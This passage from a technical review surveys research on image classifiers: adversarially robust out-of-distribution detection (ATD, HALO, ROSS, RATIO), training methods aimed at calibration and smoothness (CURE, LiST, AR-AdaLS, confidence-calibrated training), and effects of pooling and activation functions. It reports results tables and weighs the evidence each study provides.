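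ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) separates detection from classification. A robust classifier supplies the features, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A generator produces features of unfamiliar images to try to fool the discriminator. Training perturbs real images, both familiar and unfamiliar, but not the generated features. Perturbing those as well made the results worse.

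The robust features were essential. Under the double attack, the full method reached an AUROC of 69.3%. This fell to 51.1% when the discriminator used robust features but was trained without perturbed images, and to 2.9% when the features came from a standard network. So a robust classifier doesn't protect detection by itself, but its features can provide much of what a robust detector needs.

ATD generates outliers because Azizmalayeri and colleagues expect ALOE to work only if its training outliers resemble the unfamiliar images it is later given. RODEO (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) also aims to provide better training outliers, using a pretrained image-text model.

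HALO again uses a single classifier and takes its outliers from a dataset. It extends TRADES by also applying the penalty on output changes to outliers and by rewarding nearly equal class probabilities on them. It also borrows a term from helper-based adversarial training, which perturbs familiar images twice as far as usual and trains on them with the label a standard network assigns at the usual distance. This term discourages the network from keeping its predictions constant over a larger distance than necessary, which would reduce accuracy.

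To isolate the effect on detection, Lyons Keenan and colleagues adjusted four methods until their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were about the same. The AUROC values are averages over six OOD datasets and three training runs:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, no attack | Attack on familiar images | Attack on OOD images | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.6% | 48.0% | 71.9% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 46.3% |
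| Helper-based adversarial training | 83.6% | 47.6% | 76.3% | 58.2% | 62.6% | 43.7% |
| HALO without the helper term | 83.4% | 47.1% | 90.2% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| HALO | 84.2% | 47.6% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 60.4% |

Models with the same robust accuracy can thus differ by more than 16 points in AUROC under the double attack. Adding the outlier terms improved detection with and without an attack, without reducing accuracy. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from perturbing the outliers, because TRADES and helper-based training used no outliers. The stepwise results of Chen and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

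### The cost on clean images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also retrained earlier methods under the same conditions. Averaging their results over the six OOD datasets gives these values:

| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with unaltered outliers | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 35.9% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 61.8% |

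On clean images, HALO's AUROC is 5.5 points lower than that of standard training on unaltered outliers, and ALOE's is 20 points lower. The standard model's result is somewhat inflated because its training outliers came from the same collection as one of the test datasets, though from different classes. It scored 99.97% on that dataset. On CIFAR-100, the hardest of the six test datasets, it scored 90.6% and HALO scored 83.4%.

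ALOE did worse under attack than TRADES, even though only ALOE trains on perturbed outliers. Training on perturbed outliers therefore doesn't guarantee better protection at 8/255, and the result also depends on how the method balances its goals. HALO has separate terms for clean and perturbed images, while ALOE trains only on perturbed ones. This difference may help explain the gap, though no experiment isolates it.

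ATD's 48.9% is far below the 69.3% in its original paper, which used different OOD datasets and took ATD's features from a classifier trained with extra images. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave both methods extra data, ATD averaged 59.1% under the double attack and HALO averaged 60.8%. But ATD's average depends heavily on MNIST digits, on which it scored 95.9%. Without MNIST, ATD averaged 51.8% and HALO averaged 59.1%.

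Attacks give only an upper bound on a detector's robustness, as they do for a classifier's. For HALO, several checks suggest that this bound is not far from the true value. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 120 lowered the AUROC under the double attack by less than 0.1 points. Square Attack and perturbations made for ATD both did less damage than PGD. If HALO only masked its gradients, attacks that don't use them should have done more damage.

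Distance-based detectors are not always the better choice for a network trained with HALO, although they held up relatively well on ordinary robust models. HALO with plain confidence reached 89.9% on clean images and 61.8% under the double attack, while a variant of the Mahalanobis detector reached 83.2% and 59.6%. HALO's training acts directly on the output probabilities, which favours scores based on them.

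### Harder datasets

None of these methods offers much protection when the familiar dataset is CIFAR-100. In the tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, no method reached an AUROC of 50% under the double attack on any OOD dataset. With robust accuracy again roughly equal, HALO scored 77.2% for detection on clean images and TRADES scored 69.5%, but both averaged 30% under the double attack. ATD's original paper reports 55.3% for CIFAR-100, with its own choice of OOD datasets.

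The number of classes is not the main reason. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on only 25 of the 100 classes, its AUROC against CIFAR-10 images under the double attack was 30.7%, compared with 24.1% with all 100. They suspect that the size of the dataset or the variety of its images matters more.

Detection can be much more robust when the familiar images are uniform and the OOD images look nothing like them. With German traffic signs as the familiar dataset and textures as the OOD images, HALO scored 99.8% without an attack and 94.3% under the double attack. These results are weak evidence of how well HALO would detect a sign from another country, which would be much harder to distinguish from the familiar ones.

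### Smoothing the score of a standard classifier

All the defences so far require special training. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leave the classifier as it is and change how the detector computes its score. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of the image with different random noise and calculates an ordinary detection score for each. It then takes the median m of the 25 scores, which a few extreme values cannot shift much, and the median distance s of the scores from m, which measures their instability. The final score is

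$$S = \min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m-t)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

where t is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed and λ is a small constant, usually 0.05. Suppose that t is 0.5. An image with a median of 0.4 keeps the score 0.4, however stable it is. An image with a median of 0.8 gets a score of 1.1 if s is 0.05, but only 0.95 if s is 0.1. The method thus rewards stability only in images that already look familiar.

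The amount of noise determines the balance between clean and attacked images. These are the AUROC values for CIFAR-10, averaged over the same six OOD datasets that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used. The attack changed either the familiar images or the OOD images, never both:

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Familiar images, 4/255 | OOD images, 4/255 | Familiar images, 8/255 | OOD images, 8/255 |
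|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 66.0% | 55.7% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Compared with the lowest noise level, this lowers AUROC on clean images by 6.4 points and raises the false positive rate from 32% to 46%, a loss they call minimal. It also raises AUROC under an attack on OOD images at 8/255 from 18.9% to 54.3%. Without smoothing, AUROC under this attack is 3.5%.

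HALO, which also used a ResNet-18, scored 77.8% and 79.6% under one-sided attacks at 8/255. Smoothing is therefore much less effective than training with perturbed outliers, and Stoica and colleagues acknowledge this by presenting it as a lightweight first line of defence. But it works with an existing classifier, and it raised the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds because a graphics processor can handle the 25 copies together.

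The stability reward contributes less than the method's name suggests. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the scores of familiar images were less stable than those of OOD images, so stability alone gave average AUROCs of 34% and 38%. The median alone came within 0.03 points of the full method on both datasets. Most of the protection there probably comes from using noise to average out the attack.

The main tests attacked the original score, not the smoothed one. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the smoothed score at 4/255, in a test that used only five noisy copies per image. This attack was weaker, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. On CIFAR-100, even the best versions of the method stayed below 45% at 8/255, although the attacker could change only one group of images.

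## Training experiments that target calibration, detection or smoothness directly

Training experiments change one property on purpose and then measure others, so they provide better evidence about causes than surveys of published models. A survey cannot show whether a smoother classifier is more robust because it is smoother.

### Penalising curvature

Adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss near test images. This could be what makes the network robust, or only a side effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by reducing the curvature directly. Their method, CURE (curvature regularization), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the unaltered image:

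$$\ell(x) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2, \qquad z=\frac{\operatorname{sign}\nabla\ell(x)}{\|\operatorname{sign}\nabla\ell(x)\|}$$

The training program first computes the gradient of the loss at the image and keeps only its signs, scaled to a total length of 1, as the direction z. It then moves the image a distance h in that direction, computes the gradient again and penalises the squared length of the difference between the two gradients. If the gradient changes from (3, 1) to (5, 1), the penalty is 4 before weighting by γ. The penalty is zero when the gradient stays the same, however steep the loss is. Penalising curvature in all 3,072 directions would take far too long, so the method uses one direction in which the loss usually curves strongly.

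Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took normally trained networks and trained them with this penalty for another 20 epochs. They then attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network and measure | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
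| WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with the smaller network and 90% with the larger one, gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 percentage points. On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, its robust accuracy was 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier papers with different training schedules, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

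The robustness seems real. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left it at 44.5%. AutoAttack, which did not exist at the time, might have lowered the figures somewhat further.

CURE does involve a form of attack, because x + hz is the kind of image that FGSM produces. But training never includes a classification loss on that image and uses it only to keep the slope of the loss similar at x and x + hz, so the network's robustness must come from the smoothness of the loss.

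The experiment separates curvature from slope less well. When a network classifies an image correctly with high confidence, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, so a penalty on changes in the gradient also keeps the slope low nearby.

A network trained with CURE had very similar curvature to one trained on adversarial examples, so curvature probably doesn't explain the remaining gap in robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have other effects that their second-order analysis misses, or that they chose poor values for γ and h. The form of the penalty also matters. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a different penalty on non-linearity produced only half the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

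CURE also lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by almost 14 points. Robust models can therefore have lower clean accuracy even without training on attacked images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not measure these networks' calibration or OOD detection.

### Choosing the Lipschitz constant by calibration

In a Lipschitz-constrained network, every layer has a limit on how much it can stretch distances, and the product of these limits is an upper bound L for the whole network. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) used such networks to study how smoothness affects calibration. Since temperature rescaling also rescales the Lipschitz constant, they looked for a value of L at which a network would be calibrated without rescaling.

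Rescaling the logits after training has a different effect from changing the limit on L during training. A network trained with L = 1 was underconfident, and multiplying its logits by about 1.85 gave the best calibration. Among networks trained with higher limits, calibration was best at an L of about 32. A network with a higher limit can learn to classify more accurately, so it has to be more confident to be calibrated.

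LiST (Lipschitz scaling training) finds the limit automatically:

1. Set aside 10% of the training images and start with L = 1.
2. Train the network for one epoch under the current limit.
3. Find the temperature T that minimises the cross-entropy loss on the images set aside.
4. Replace L by L/T, adjust the layers to the new limit and return to step 2.
5. When L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, fix it and train for another 100 epochs on all the images.

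If the limit L is 20 and the best temperature is 0.8, the network is underconfident, and L rises to 25. If the best temperature is then 1.25, the network is overconfident, and L falls back to 20. On CIFAR-10, the search took about 2,200 epochs, and L settled near 35. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other.

Chiron and colleagues also prove that a calibrated limit in this sense exists if the best temperature is below 1 for a small L, above 1 for a large L and changes continuously between them, because it must then equal 1 somewhere. They have not proved that only one such L exists, or that the best temperature changes continuously with L in real training.

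The table gives their main results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Guaranteed accuracy is for a smaller ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, so it can exceed the robust accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy | Robust accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.95% | 4.72% | +4.70 points | 0.28% | – |
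| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.99% | 7.67% | +7.63 points | 61.88% | – |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 23.02% | −23.02 points | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 13.46% | −13.45 points | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 1.60% | +1.48 points | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 5.51% | +5.51 points | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST | 86.59% | 0.79% | −0.15 points | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| LiST, larger margins | 76.93% | 1.17% | +0.11 points | 53.04% | 63.06% |

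The networks with a fixed L are the most informative part of this experiment because they share an architecture and loss. Raising L from 1 to 128 changed them from severely underconfident to overconfident. Smoothness therefore affects calibration, but a smoother network isn't necessarily better calibrated. The network with L = 4 also had higher robust accuracy than the smoothest one, which had L = 1.

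LiST had the lowest ECE in the comparison, but its robust accuracy was almost 19 points below that of adversarial training at nearly the same clean accuracy. Subtracting a constant from the correct logit in the loss, which encourages larger margins, narrowed the gap to 9 points but reduced clean accuracy by 10 points. However, LiST provides guarantees that adversarial training does not.

Chiron and colleagues compared all methods without temperature rescaling. This favours LiST, which already fits a temperature after every epoch. Rescaling the adversarially trained network with a similar set of images would keep its robust accuracy of 62% and might reduce or eliminate LiST's advantage in ECE.

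The adversarially trained network in this comparison is overconfident, unlike most models in RobustBench. This is consistent with the theory, since 200 epochs may have been enough for the network to fit most of the attacked training images. The result is further evidence that adversarial training does not always cause underconfidence.

In single runs, LiST also kept the ECE low on other datasets, at 1.61% on CIFAR-100 and 2.11% on Tiny-ImageNet. A separate run on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 1.27%, so results may vary more than the three runs in the table suggest. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, the calibrated limit fell to about 5, so it depends on the amount of data as well as the task. Chiron and colleagues leave OOD detection to future work.

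### Softer labels for easily attacked images

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared test images on a single standard classifier. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation, by Euclidean length, that changed the predicted label. They then sorted the images into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest to attack.

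On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally largest for easily attacked images. The main exception was the most easily attacked group on ImageNet, which was relatively well calibrated. The images hardest to attack had an ECE close to zero.

This finding compares different images on the same classifier, so it does not show that robust models are better calibrated than standard ones. The pattern is also partly arithmetic. Overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, and images far from a decision boundary are nearly all classified correctly, so overconfidence on them must be small.

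A change in the scale of the logits can even reverse the pattern. Suppose that a two-class model has a margin of 1 on easily attacked images, with 60% accuracy, and a margin of 6 on hard-to-attack images, with 99% accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence with all logits divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily attacked images | 60% | 73% | 52% |
| Hard-to-attack images | 99% | 99.8% | 65% |

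In the original model, the easily attacked images are worse calibrated, with a gap of 13 points compared with about 1 point for the hard-to-attack images. After the division, the hard-to-attack images are worse calibrated, with a gap of 34 points compared with about 8 for the easily attacked ones. The division doesn't change the smallest harmful perturbation for each image. Adversarial training changes both the distances to the boundary and the scale of the logits, so Qin and colleagues' finding doesn't predict its effect on calibration.

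It did lead to a useful training method, which they call adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS). Ordinary label smoothing uses the same target probability for the correct class of every image, but AR-AdaLS chooses a separate target for each of the ten groups. After each epoch, it compares confidence and accuracy in the corresponding group of validation images and updates the target t for the correct class:

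$$t \leftarrow t - \alpha\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

where α sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1, a group with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy has its target lowered by 0.01. If the group becomes underconfident, the target rises again, up to a maximum of 1.

The method uses attacks only to sort the images and trains on clean ones. It therefore tests whether information about attacks can improve calibration, not whether making a network robust does. These are the ECEs for the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture, averaged over four runs:

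| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Standard, with temperature rescaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Adaptive label smoothing, one group | 1.23% | 2.65% |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64% | 2.27% |
| MixUp | 0.78% | 1.69% |

Comparing one group with ten isolates the effect of sorting the images. Sorting roughly halved the ECE on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the ECE by 0.38 points, slightly more than the variation between runs with one group (±0.31 points). Sorting helped more on corrupted images. In tests with a smaller network on CIFAR-10-C, the average ECE was 16.7% for standard training, 9.6% with one group and 6.4% with ten. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, temperature rescaling had an ECE of 14.0%, only slightly worse than the 13.2% of the best version of AR-AdaLS.

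Qin and colleagues did not compare this with sorting the images by another measure of difficulty, so the benefit may come from identifying difficult images rather than from anything specific to attacks. For detecting CIFAR-100 images with a CIFAR-10 classifier, AR-AdaLS had an AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary label smoothing. They give no corresponding figure for standard training, and label smoothing can harm detection, so it is unclear whether AR-AdaLS detects unfamiliar images better than an ordinary network.

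### Training against underconfidence

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, reversed the usual aim of an attack. Their inverse attack searches for a perturbation that leaves the predicted label correct but makes the classifier as unsure as possible. It minimises the sum of two cross-entropy losses:

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\, L\big(f(x+\delta),\,u\big)$$

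The first term keeps the probability of the correct class y high, and the second pulls all probabilities towards the uniform distribution u. With ten classes and λ = 5, the sum is smallest when the correct class has probability 25% and every other class about 8.3%. Like PGD, the search uses the sign of the gradient, but it descends instead of ascending.

With perturbations limited to 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the attack lowered a standard ResNet-18's confidence to 69 points below its accuracy. The perturbations hardly transferred to networks with other architectures. Images made to cause underconfidence in one network left the others slightly overconfident, so ordinary image noise is unlikely to have the same effect.

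Inverse adversarial training generates such images throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly with high confidence. Cheng and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with PGD training, confidence-calibrated adversarial training and other methods. Networks trained on inverse examples alone resisted the inverse attack best and had some resistance to PGD. Training on both inverse and adversarial examples gave about the same robust accuracy as PGD training. Under inverse attacks with budgets below 0.08, this combination was also better calibrated than inverse training alone.

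Ordinary adversarial training already provides some protection against the inverse attack. If the correct class has a probability of at least 40% under the worst permitted perturbation, it has at least 40% under every inverse perturbation of the same size. Adding inverse examples therefore amounts to adding milder attacks, which could raise confidence the same way adding clean images does. Cheng and colleagues did not test this alternative explanation.

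The paper also reports no ECE for clean images, so it is unclear whether the method corrects the underconfidence that the surveys found there. It is an unfinished draft with two blank results tables, and its formula for the signed calibration score has the opposite sign from the reported results. The paper shows that attacks can cause underconfidence, but it is weak evidence that this training improves calibration in general.

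### Lowering confidence as perturbations grow

Ordinary adversarial training keeps the correct label as the target throughout the perturbation budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that high confidence at the edge of this region is likely to continue beyond it, where it is no longer justified. Their method lowers the target confidence as the perturbation grows. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels. For the other half, the program searches for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest probability, and sets the target to

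$$\lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\,u, \qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

where e<sub>y</sub> gives all the probability to the correct class. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 100% on the clean image, 41% at a tenth of the budget and about 10% at half the budget. From there on, the target is practically uniform.

The network thus learns to give attacked images low confidence instead of classifying them correctly, and a confidence threshold then rejects them. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepts 99% of the clean images it labels correctly, and they let every method reject images in the same way. They used seven kinds of attack to search for wrong predictions confident enough to pass the threshold. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20. The errors under attack and on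 corrupted images count only images that pass the threshold.

| Training | Error on clean images, no rejection | Error under ℓ∞ attack, 0.03 | Error under ℓ2 attack, 2 | Error on corrupted images | Attacked noise images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.3% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial, half attacked images | 16.6% | 62.7% | 98.4% | 16.2% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial, all attacked images | 19.4% | 59.9% | 98.3% | 19.6% | 72.5% |
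| Confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 68.4% | 52.2% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

The fairest comparison is with adversarial training on half attacked images, because both methods then train on the same mixture of clean and attacked images. Confidence-calibrated training was somewhat worse under the ℓ∞ attack it had trained on, but much better under the ℓ2 attack, which neither method had trained on. It also lost much less clean accuracy. On SVHN, it was better under both attacks, with errors of 39.1% and 29.0%, against 56.0% and 99.4% for adversarial training.

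These figures may still be too favourable to the new method. On SVHN, the best single attack caused an error of 23.6%, while combining all the attacks and restarts raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the best single attack came within 4 points of the combined result. A network that takes so many attempts to attack may have weaknesses that the tests did not find.

Low confidence also extended to inputs far from the training data. The last column of the table uses random noise that an attacker has altered to raise the classifier's confidence. Adversarially trained networks accepted about three quarters of these images, and the confidence-calibrated network accepted none. A Mahalanobis detector with a standard network also accepted only 2.4%. These results are weak evidence about unfamiliar photographs, which are much harder to distinguish from familiar ones.

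Despite its name, the method does not reliably improve calibration on clean images. When Qin and colleagues used it to train their WideResNet, the ECE was 2.37% on CIFAR-10 and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.49% and 6.11% for the standard network.

Relying on rejection also limits its use. An attacker could make the hospital's classifier reject scans that it would otherwise label correctly. Rejection is safer than a confident mistake if a radiologist can review the scans, but not if the system has to decide by itself.

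### Worst-case training on unfamiliar images

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) presented RATIO (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution) in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. Like ALOE, RATIO uses worst-case training on both familiar images and outliers, and its outliers are real images. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from a large collection of small web photographs, and the ℓ2 budget was 0.25 or 0.5 for familiar images and 1 for outliers.

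Their comparison includes methods with only some of these ingredients. Outlier Exposure uses unaltered outliers, and ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) perturbs only the outliers. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last column gives the AUROC when an attacker perturbs OOD images, within an ℓ2 budget of 1, to raise the classifier's confidence. Both AUROC columns are averages over several OOD datasets not used in training.

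| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ECE after rescaling | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 2.8% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 2.2% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 2.2% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
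| RATIO, budget 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 2.7% | 95.0% | 84.3% |
| RATIO, budget 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 2.8% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

Adversarial training again worsened detection on unattacked images, and the larger budget worsened it more. RATIO more than reversed this loss. At a budget of 0.5, its AUROC was higher than adversarial training's by 6.7 points without an attack and by 26.2 points under attack, and its robust accuracy was 2.9 points higher. On CIFAR-100 with the same budget, RATIO raised AUROC from 75.6% to 87.0% without an attack and from 29.9% to 55.5% under attack, and raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 45.6%.

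The ACET network was never trained on perturbed versions of familiar images, but it still classified 52.3% of them correctly under attack. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore misleading details in outliers also learns to ignore them in familiar images. The effect depends strongly on the dataset. ACET's robust accuracy was 28.8% on SVHN, whose house numbers don't look much like the outliers, and 6.2% on Restricted ImageNet, where the limit on perturbation size was different.

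The networks differed in architecture and number of training images, which makes the cause of the results harder to identify. ACET used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 because its training failed with the ResNet-50 that the other methods used. Its difference from Outlier Exposure is probably too large for the architecture to explain, but the architecture may have affected the exact figure. RATIO trained on more images than plain adversarial training. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on perturbed familiar images and unaltered outliers, which would show how much of RATIO's gain in robust accuracy came from perturbing the outliers.

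RATIO did not improve calibration. Augustin and colleagues report ECE only after temperature rescaling, so their results don't show whether the networks were originally overconfident or underconfident. After rescaling, RATIO's ECE was slightly higher than that of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, with a perturbation budget of 0.5, it was 3.2%, compared with 1.3% for adversarial training. Outlier Exposure, which provides no robustness, had an even higher ECE on CIFAR-100, at 7.2%. Training a network to be unsure about outliers can therefore improve detection while making its confidence on in-distribution images harder to calibrate with a single temperature.

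### Pooling and activation functions

Changes to the network's architecture may also affect confidence. Grabinski and colleagues examined a different pooling method and a learned activation function in robust CIFAR-10 models.

Most convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their grids of features. If a network keeps every second value, the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 0, 0, but the same pattern shifted by one position becomes 1, 1. A tiny change in the input can therefore cause a large change in the output, a problem called aliasing. Frequency low cut pooling avoids aliasing by first removing patterns that are too fine for the smaller grid.

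A PreActResNet-18 with this pooling method assigned high confidence to its correct predictions and lower confidence to its mistakes. Ten training runs with different random seeds gave similar distributions of confidence. On clean images, the network's confidence separated correct predictions from mistakes better than that of another robust model with the same architecture. But the comparison model came from another research group and was trained with a different method, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. Among several pooling methods tested with adversarial training, this one had the highest AUROC under attack but was no better than the baseline on clean images.

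There is even less evidence on activation functions. It consists of one WideResNet-28-10 with a learned activation function, which did only slightly better on clean images than one robust model with ReLU. Grabinski and colleagues call the basis for their conclusion sparse. They write that this was the only RobustBench model without ReLU, although Croce and colleagues had found two that use Swish.

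These comparisons also don't measure calibration. A better test would train the same network several times with each activation function, keep everything else the same and report ECE as well.

### Links between the properties

The experiments support the claim that smoothness makes networks more robust. CURE made networks robust by smoothing the loss, without training them to classify attacked images, although adversarial training still gave more robustness. Smoothness also affects calibration, mainly by limiting the size of the logits. A tighter limit improves calibration if the network is overconfident and worsens it if the network is underconfident.

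A link from robustness to calibration has much less support. Adversarially trained networks can be underconfident or overconfident, and AR-AdaLS improves calibration without training on adversarial images.

Detection depends more on how the network behaves around unfamiliar images than on how robust it is on familiar ones. RATIO greatly improved detection but changed robust accuracy only slightly. Results from ACET suggest that training on perturbed outliers can also make classification more robust, but the size of this effect varied widely between datasets.

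None of these studies reports calibration, OOD detection and a direct measure of steepness or curvature for the same networks. Measuring the calibration and OOD detection of networks trained with CURE would show whether smoothing the loss has the same side effects as adversarial training.
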